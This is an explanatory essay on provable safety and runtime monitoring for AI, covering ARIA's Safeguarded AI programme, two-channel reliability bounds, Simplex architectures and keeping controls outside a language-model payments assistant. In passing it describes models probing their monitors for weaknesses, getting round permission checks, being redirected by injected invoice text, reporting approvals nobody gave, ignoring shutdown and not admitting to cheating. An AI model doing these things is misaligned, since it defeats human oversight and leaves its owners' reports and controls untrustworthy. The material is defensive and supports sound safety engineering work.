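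The argument requires the true model to be on the list. If the real cause is a dishonest employee and no model includes one, the bound is not guaranteed to hold. The weights are also hard to compute exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate them and improve with more training, but the bound is only an estimate until someone proves a limit on the approximation's error.

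### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal with others, had made a stronger claim in the title of a 2023 paper, which called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

The plan that Dalrymple and colleagues describe starts with simple physical devices. Engineers would prove from physics that a sensor, a memory chip or a processor meets its specification, and that any tampering will show. A device might, for example, erase its secret keys when someone opens it. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs build on the proofs of the parts. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs, using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that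 a verifier can check.

This would address a real weakness, since attacks such as flipping bits in memory bypass proofs that assume the hardware works correctly. But a claim that proof is the only path requires evidence both that proof can control such systems and that nothing else can. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously say that their approach may be necessary, and they recommend pursuing it alongside testing and interpretability.

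### Models of bodies and societies

Critics of these proposals point out that engineers have no such proofs for today's physical technologies. Driverless cars, for example, do not come with a proof that they will never crash, because their world models are rough approximations. Living things are even harder to model accurately. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need measurements of its starting state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain, completed in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes.

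AI systems that write proofs quickly do not remove this difficulty, since they cannot deduce such measurements.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same point about machines that synthesise DNA. He reads Tegmark and Omohundro as wanting these machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software testing library, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper.

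The advocates' best reply is that they also propose much narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the same 2023 paper for a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires no simulation of a body, because the machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and "never make anything on this list" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. Other examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time.

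This reply succeeds for the narrow properties, but the certificate then doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, just as "never pay these known fraudsters" does not cover a new one. The advocates also sometimes propose broader properties. Another example in the same paper by Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. The critics' objection still applies here because the system's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease in general.

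Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The attacker can also learn from failed attempts, and much harm is unplanned.

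Dalrymple's plan already avoids the hardest cases by asking for applications that scientists understand well and that stay predictable despite small differences in starting conditions. Electricity grids and supply chains are plausible candidates. His list of areas to explore also includes epidemics and the weather, which fit these criteria less well.

### Specifications of harm and real interests

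Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that people disagree about borderline cases.

One remedy is to learn the specification from human behaviour, but even unlimited data may fit several sets of preferences. Suppose the owner of the payments assistant always pays invoices early. The owner may value the suppliers' goodwill or just fear late fees. Both explanations fit every past payment, but they imply different decisions when a supplier charges no late fees and cash is short.

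Measurable substitutes have a different weakness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The number of complaints from suppliers may be a good guide to whether payments are going well, as long as nobody tries to minimise it. An assistant trying to minimise complaints could overpay every supplier. A proof would make matters worse, because it would certify that the assistant meets the wrong target.

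Advocates reply that a system can have a clear specification even if its parts do not. Correct recognition of a pedestrian is hard to define, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much clearer. They also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can choose between them.

These replies help with collisions and power cuts, but not much with the assistant's fifth property, because no event at the level of the whole system corresponds to "real interests". The owner can certify some of what those interests usually require, such as never paying the same invoice twice, but has to judge the rest case by case.

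### Large networks

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully, and that a proof that ignores rounding is irrelevant to the network as it actually runs.

This objection applies to proofs about the weights of the largest models, but not to the whole approach, because the verifier can check each output instead. If a large model proposes a schedule for an electricity grid, a much simpler program can test the schedule against a model of the grid before anyone uses it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a system that is impossible to interpret, as long as its outputs pass. Checking outputs works for schedules, designs and programs, but less well for conversation, where each answer would need a specification of harmful text.

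Some advocates would rather use AI only to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supports this as one measure among several, but doubts that such software can compete with machine learning where machine learning is strongest. He adds that anyone can turn an advisory tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. Dalrymple accepts that a safe system matters only if people will use it instead of less safe ones. He hoped that verified systems could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI while the safer approach matured. Nobody has shown that they can, or that this would be enough to keep developers from using unrestricted AI.

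### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that a world model leaves the original problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort listing the threats and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge each assumption. In the car example, a reviewer who reads "the brakes deliver at least 5" may well ask about ice. The same assumption could go unnoticed in a million miles of test drives in California.

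The reply is a good reason to write world models, but it does not answer the objection, because an explicit assumption can still be false and a reviewer cannot challenge something the model omits. Proof alone cannot certify an outcome in the world, since evidence that the model is accurate has to come from observation. The approach is therefore more convincing for brakes and power lines, where that evidence is strong, than for societies.

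### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 plan divided the programme into work on formal languages and tools, machine learning, and applications. He wanted to show, in at least one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid, that an AI system with a proved safety bound could outperform existing methods. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems.

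ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that June, offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for all the machine learning work. ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

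The agency then dropped its planned call for applications that control physical equipment. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The original plan was to keep powerful models in a secure facility and release only narrower systems with proofs. That plan offers much less protection if anyone can get a powerful model elsewhere.

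Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann cites the pace of AI progress and says that timely international agreement on Dalrymple's approach has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for this work. Three to six teams were to receive about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team, with £2–3 million, attacks what they build. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one of attacks and one of review. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, and a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in use. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects.

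ARIA cancelled the machine learning award before the work began, and none of its stated reasons for the change was a failed proof or a wrong world model, so the change does not refute the original idea. But the idea still lacks its most important evidence, a physical system under AI control with a proved bound on harm. The new projects concern software, where even the critics agree that proofs can work.

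Some of the original research continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certificates for AI agents and on new kinds of world model. One team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. For models of epidemics, the climate and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would show that a model's parts do not contradict one another, but not that its predictions are right.

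## Combining a tested model with a proved monitor in high-stakes use

Nobody has yet proved a bound on harm for an AI system that controls physical equipment. Engineers of reactors and aircraft have long taken a more modest approach to software they cannot prove correct. They test the complex part and build a simpler part that they can prove correct and that can stop the complex one. The payments assistant and its monitor work this way.

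### The two-channel result

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, asked what these two claims together imply about the reliability of the whole system.

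Multiplying two failure rates gives the wrong answer. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. If a rare kind of pipe break accounts for one demand in 1,000 and defeats both channels, the pair also fails on one demand in 1,000, not one in a million. In general,

P(both fail) = a × b + Cov(θA, θB),

where a and b are the two failure rates, and θA and θB are the chances that each channel fails on a given demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are difficult for both channels. Experiments with separately written programs show that such overlap is common, and assessors rarely know how large it is.

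Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using the probability that the simple channel is imperfect instead of the probability that it fails on a given demand. A channel is perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. A given program either has a fault or does not, so one can think of pB as the share of faulty programs among all those that the same development process might have produced.

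The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= pA × pB.

The last step holds because imperfection is a fixed fact about B, so it gives no information about whether A will mishandle the next random demand. The bound also holds if the same cases are difficult for both channels, because it is already calculated for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

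With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, suggest that a reactor might face two demands a year, in which case it would fail to shut down at most about once in 50,000 years. Showing this failure rate by tests alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. The claim about A needs only 3,000, and the rest of the evidence comes from analysing B.

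### When someone chooses the cases

The derivation assumes random demands, such as the pipe breaks that a reactor's protection software must handle. A fraudster, however, deliberately looks for the invoice that the payments assistant handles worst. If the fraudster can reliably make the assistant request a forbidden payment, pA is 1 for those cases, however low it was in tests.

The model itself can have the same effect. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, for example. If a model searches for flaws in its monitor, the two failures are no longer unrelated, because the model misbehaves exactly where the monitor is weak. The product is then invalid, but a weaker bound still holds:

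P(system fails) ≤ P(B is imperfect) = pB.

In the example, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The new bound is the chance that the monitor has a flaw, not the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it every day, but there is a 99% chance that no attack ever succeeds. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is much worse, because a fraudster can keep trying until one succeeds.

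The value of pB must also suit the threat. Against an attacker, B has to be perfect on every input that anyone could construct, including those that would never arise by accident. For ordinary use, Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker standard called quasi-perfection. If a reactor faces 100 demands in its lifetime, a channel that fails on one demand in 10,000 is almost as good as a perfect one. That standard gives little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one failing input.

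### Doubts about the numbers

Assessors do not know pA or pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make B less trustworthy too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are now the assessors' own probabilities. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the recommended limit on such claims for British civil nuclear systems. The bound in the example becomes two in 100,000. Improving both channels until PA and PB are 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

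Assessors can also multiply the claimed bounds and add their doubts, which requires no assumption about how their beliefs are linked. If they are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

PB is the least well-supported number. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for carefully verified software but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. PB has to cover the whole channel, including its specification and its connections to other systems. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in these parts of three verified prototypes, so even 10⁻² is optimistic for anything much larger than a payment counter.

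### False alarms

A monitor can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their cockpit displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's designers had considered such a rate impossible, so the monitor treated the data as faulty and reset part of the electronics. The monitor did what its specification required, and no proof about its code would have prevented the reset.

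Measures meant to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two computers that controlled the fuel pumps had faults. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms.

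Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This would reveal the problem hours earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. More generally, they want a monitor to check a property that matters for the safety of the whole system rather than a detailed requirement that the main software probably meets anyway.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. A false alarm from the payment monitor delays an invoice, but one that resets a pilot's instruments during a stall may be as dangerous as the fault its monitor was meant to detect.

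### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a method for systems that have to keep operating, such as an aircraft in flight, and so can't be shut down the way a protection system shuts down a reactor. A monitor watches an unproved primary controller and replaces or changes the controller's commands before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches to a simpler backup controller. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can:

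1. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, remove or alter any.
2. A small checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

The answer is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program, and it would still be correct if a person did the sorting by hand.

Checking a flight command is harder because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. The monitor only has to determine whether the backup could still recover the aircraft afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between allowed states and safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is safe if the backup can avoid every forbidden state from then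 on. For the braking car in the last section, the safe states are those in which v² ≤ 2ad.

Engineers first prove that the backup controller, starting from any safe state, keeps the system in safe states. They then prove that the monitor always hands control to the backup before the system leaves those states. Neither proof depends on the primary controller, so the guarantee holds whatever that controller does. In practice, the monitor must switch slightly early because it checks the state only at intervals and the backup takes time to act.

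Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when the primary controller changes, or find a harder proof when it becomes more complex. An owner who installs a new language model every few months has to repeat the behavioural tests each time, but can keep the proof about the monitor as long as the proof's assumptions still hold.

### Aircraft that override their pilots

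Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. The secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, monitors a human instead of a program. It predicts an F-16 fighter's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over at about his instructor's third radio call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above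 the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to Air Combat Command, 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing produced no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but its record shows that a simple component can safely override a primary controller that nobody can verify.

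A newer system avoids abrupt switches. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, continuously blend two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

λ is 0 in ordinary flight and rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. The researchers tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed it. Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The stronger evidence is the proof, and the flights help to check that the real aircraft behaves like the mathematical model in it.

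The backup can also be a neural network. In Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues' *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the backup generates a sequence of commands that should lead to safety, and a program checks the sequence before the system relies on it. If a new sequence fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In a case study of F-16 groups, neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

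### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, so it may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. A shield is a runtime monitor that replaces each unsafe action with a safe one during training, which makes it possible to train on real equipment. Developers may have to leave the shield in place after training, because a controller that never experiences the results of its unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them.

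A shield's guarantee depends on accurate information about the surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large models. In this design, large models help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects and distances that a program can check. But errors in perception carry over into that description. If a camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, both the controller and the shield receive a description without the pedestrian. C covers this kind of common cause, which a separate sensor for the shield would reduce.

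### What to keep outside the model

The same reasoning determines which decisions a language model with access to tools should not control. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the model proposes actions and a small, checked program has final authority to permit or block them.

| Control | Risk if the model has it | Arrangement outside the model |
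|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Text in an invoice persuades the model that an action is allowed. | A monitor checks every tool call against the owner's rules. |
| Credentials | The model reveals the bank password or uses it to bypass the monitor. | A gateway holds the password and uses it only for approved requests. |
| Spending limits | The model loses count or accepts an excuse for an exception. | A counter that the model cannot change adds up the payments. |
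| Approval of irreversible actions | The model reports an approval that nobody gave. | A person confirms the payee and amount through a separate channel. |
| Logging | The model leaves out or misdescribes an action. | The gateway records every request in storage that the model cannot alter. |
| Shutdown | The model ignores the instruction or finishes its task first. | An operator stops the process and cancels its access. |

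Even if a well-trained model handles all six controls correctly in thousands of tests, there is reason to move them outside the model, because those tests measure pA, which an attacker can push towards 1. A proof about the outside component does not depend on how the attacker words an invoice. Moving a control outside also takes little work, because each one needs only a few facts, such as a sum, a name or a password, and no understanding of language.

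The log also gives auditors better data for estimating the properties that nobody can prove, because it is independent of the model. Models sometimes fail to admit to cheating, so an owner who relies on a model's account of its own actions will underestimate its failure rate.

Keeping these controls outside the model is not enough if the model can reach the machines they run on. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs in time, and it works correctly despite every fault in a stated set. The first is also one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

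### When an outside monitor works

An outside monitor can prevent a harm if three conditions hold:

- Someone can define the harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it.
- The monitor can detect it before it becomes irreversible.
- The monitor can put the system into a safe state.

The theorems on halting monitors already imply most of this. The table applies the conditions to four uses.

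| Use | Definable harm | Visible in time | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Yes for a limit, only partly for fraud | Yes, because the request comes before the transfer | Hold the payment |
| Reactor | Yes, as limits on temperature, pressure and flow | Usually | Shut down and keep cooling |
| Medical advice | Partly, for example maximum doses | Sometimes, but the harm may depend on facts nobody entered | Often none, because silence can also harm |
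| Persuasion | No | Rarely, because the effect may build up over many messages | Stop the conversation, if anything shows when to do so |

In medicine, whether the three conditions hold depends on how much the system does. Sha gives the example of a pump that delivers painkillers after surgery when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump can refuse an excessive dose. It meets all three conditions, at least where a missed dose means more pain but no danger to life. A chatbot that advises the same patient about a new symptom meets none of them reliably. If it wrongly describes the symptom as harmless, a monitor would have to diagnose the patient itself to detect the error, and blocking the answer might delay treatment.

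Some errors in medical advice are easier to detect. Koomullil describes a system that recommends a drug to a patient whose kidneys are too weak for it, according to the drug's official label, yet reports 95% support for the recommendation. A monitor could block this answer because it contradicts a document the system retrieved. In a test on general-knowledge questions, Koomullil's check caught every contradiction he had inserted but also blocked 6.4% of sound answers. The check relies on a language model to recognise contradictions, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both estimates.

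Persuasion is the hardest of the four because a model may manipulate people using only true messages, and the same message may inform one reader and manipulate another. A monitor could enforce rules about form, such as a limit on the number of messages or a notice that the writer is an AI. Developers still have to estimate how often the model manipulates people, because no outside component can certify it.

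### Objections

**Lost usefulness.** A monitor that must never miss a harmful action will block some harmless ones, and a company may lose customers to a competitor without a monitor. Auto GCAS is designed to limit unnecessary interventions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists its priorities, in order, as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, which keeps pilots willing to fly with it but leaves less margin if its prediction is wrong. An owner can make a similar choice for payments, for example by requiring a person's approval only above €1,000.

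**Harm by permitted means.** The fraudulent invoice for €9,900 never triggers the spending limit. If q is the probability of harm that the rules allow, the full bound for random cases is

P(harm) ≤ q + pA × pB.

The monitor reduces only the product. If q is one in 1,000, cutting the product from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ makes almost no difference to the total. The owner can reduce q by tightening the rules or improving the model, but can measure the effect of improving the model only through tests. This objection rules out relying on the monitor alone, but the monitor is still worth having because the limit caps the loss on any day when the assistant fails.

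People may read "formally verified" as "safe", which would give them false confidence. Koomullil tested a monitor, whose checks ran in the proof language Lean, on unsafe file operations that he had inserted into an agent's work. It blocked 67% of them, short of his 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The other third passed the machine-checked test because the monitor's rules were incomplete, and its log showed which conditions to add. The monitor was still useful, because it blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar operations.

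Owners may also take more risks once they have a monitor. If they expect the monitor to catch mistakes and therefore install a model that fails ten times as often, the product pA × pB rises tenfold, and q may too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it.

### What authorities accept

Aviation already accepts a less trusted component when it is paired with a more trusted one. Its guidelines grade software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a system can achieve Level A by combining a Level C component with a Level A monitor. Sha gives the example of a Level C guidance system that steers a Level A autopilot. The ASTM standard F3269-21 and its predecessor contain the first recommendations for certifying runtime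 assurance.

Rules for machine learning in aircraft are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A further proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

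EASA asks for evidence about training data, performance within a declared set of conditions, robustness and monitoring in use. Much of this evidence is estimated. The agency says an AI tool that aviation organisations use in their work may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This arrangement divides the work in the same way as Sha's sorting example.

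Industrial standards are more cautious. IEC 61511 governs the systems that shut down chemical plants and similar processes in an emergency. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, notes that the standard does not address using neural networks in these systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in the same family, recommends against AI-based fault correction at the top three of its four safety levels. A plant can still use a neural network for ordinary control and a conventional system for shutdown.

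In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Fink and colleagues report that it and two related ISO documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. In the recommended process, a safety engineer states the requirement in words, a control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist translates those limits into logic for a verification tool.

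The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. It also requires automatic logging and a way for a person to stop the system. It does not require proof or set a maximum failure rate, so a developer can comply using only estimates.

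These duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to the amended rules in June. EASA designed its proposed specifications to carry the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation's own rules.

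### Safety cases

Regulators need a way to weigh a proof about one component against test results for another. A safety case does this by dividing a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Suppose the owner of the payments assistant claims that its payments will almost never exceed €10,000 on an ordinary day. The case might have three branches:

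- **The model.** In 3,000 simulated days, the assistant never tried to exceed the limit. The assessors take PA as 10⁻³.
- **The monitor.** A machine-checked proof covers its code, and reviewers have examined the specification. The assessors take PB as 10⁻².
- **Common causes.** The assistant and the monitor use the same table of exchange rates, and an error in it could mislead both. The assessors put C at 10⁻⁴.

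The bound is 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or about 1.1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the exchange rates, so a separate source of rates for the monitor would help more than further tests of the model. The case needs another calculation for days when someone is attacking, because the first branch then gives no protection and the bound rises to about 1%. To lower that bound, the owner has to improve the evidence for the monitor.

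The assessors can also use the proof to identify what else to investigate, because each of its assumptions needs its own evidence. Some of this evidence will be statistical, and the assessors' doubts about it belong in PB or C.

These probabilities are the assessors' judgements, and other experts may choose different values. The structure makes it easier to see where they disagree. For example, a critic who accepts the proof but doubts the exchange rates can change C and recalculate the bound. After deployment, the gateway's log can also show that a claim was wrong. If the assistant tries to exceed the limit five times in its first 100 days, the assessors cannot keep PA at 10⁻³, even if the monitor blocked every attempt.
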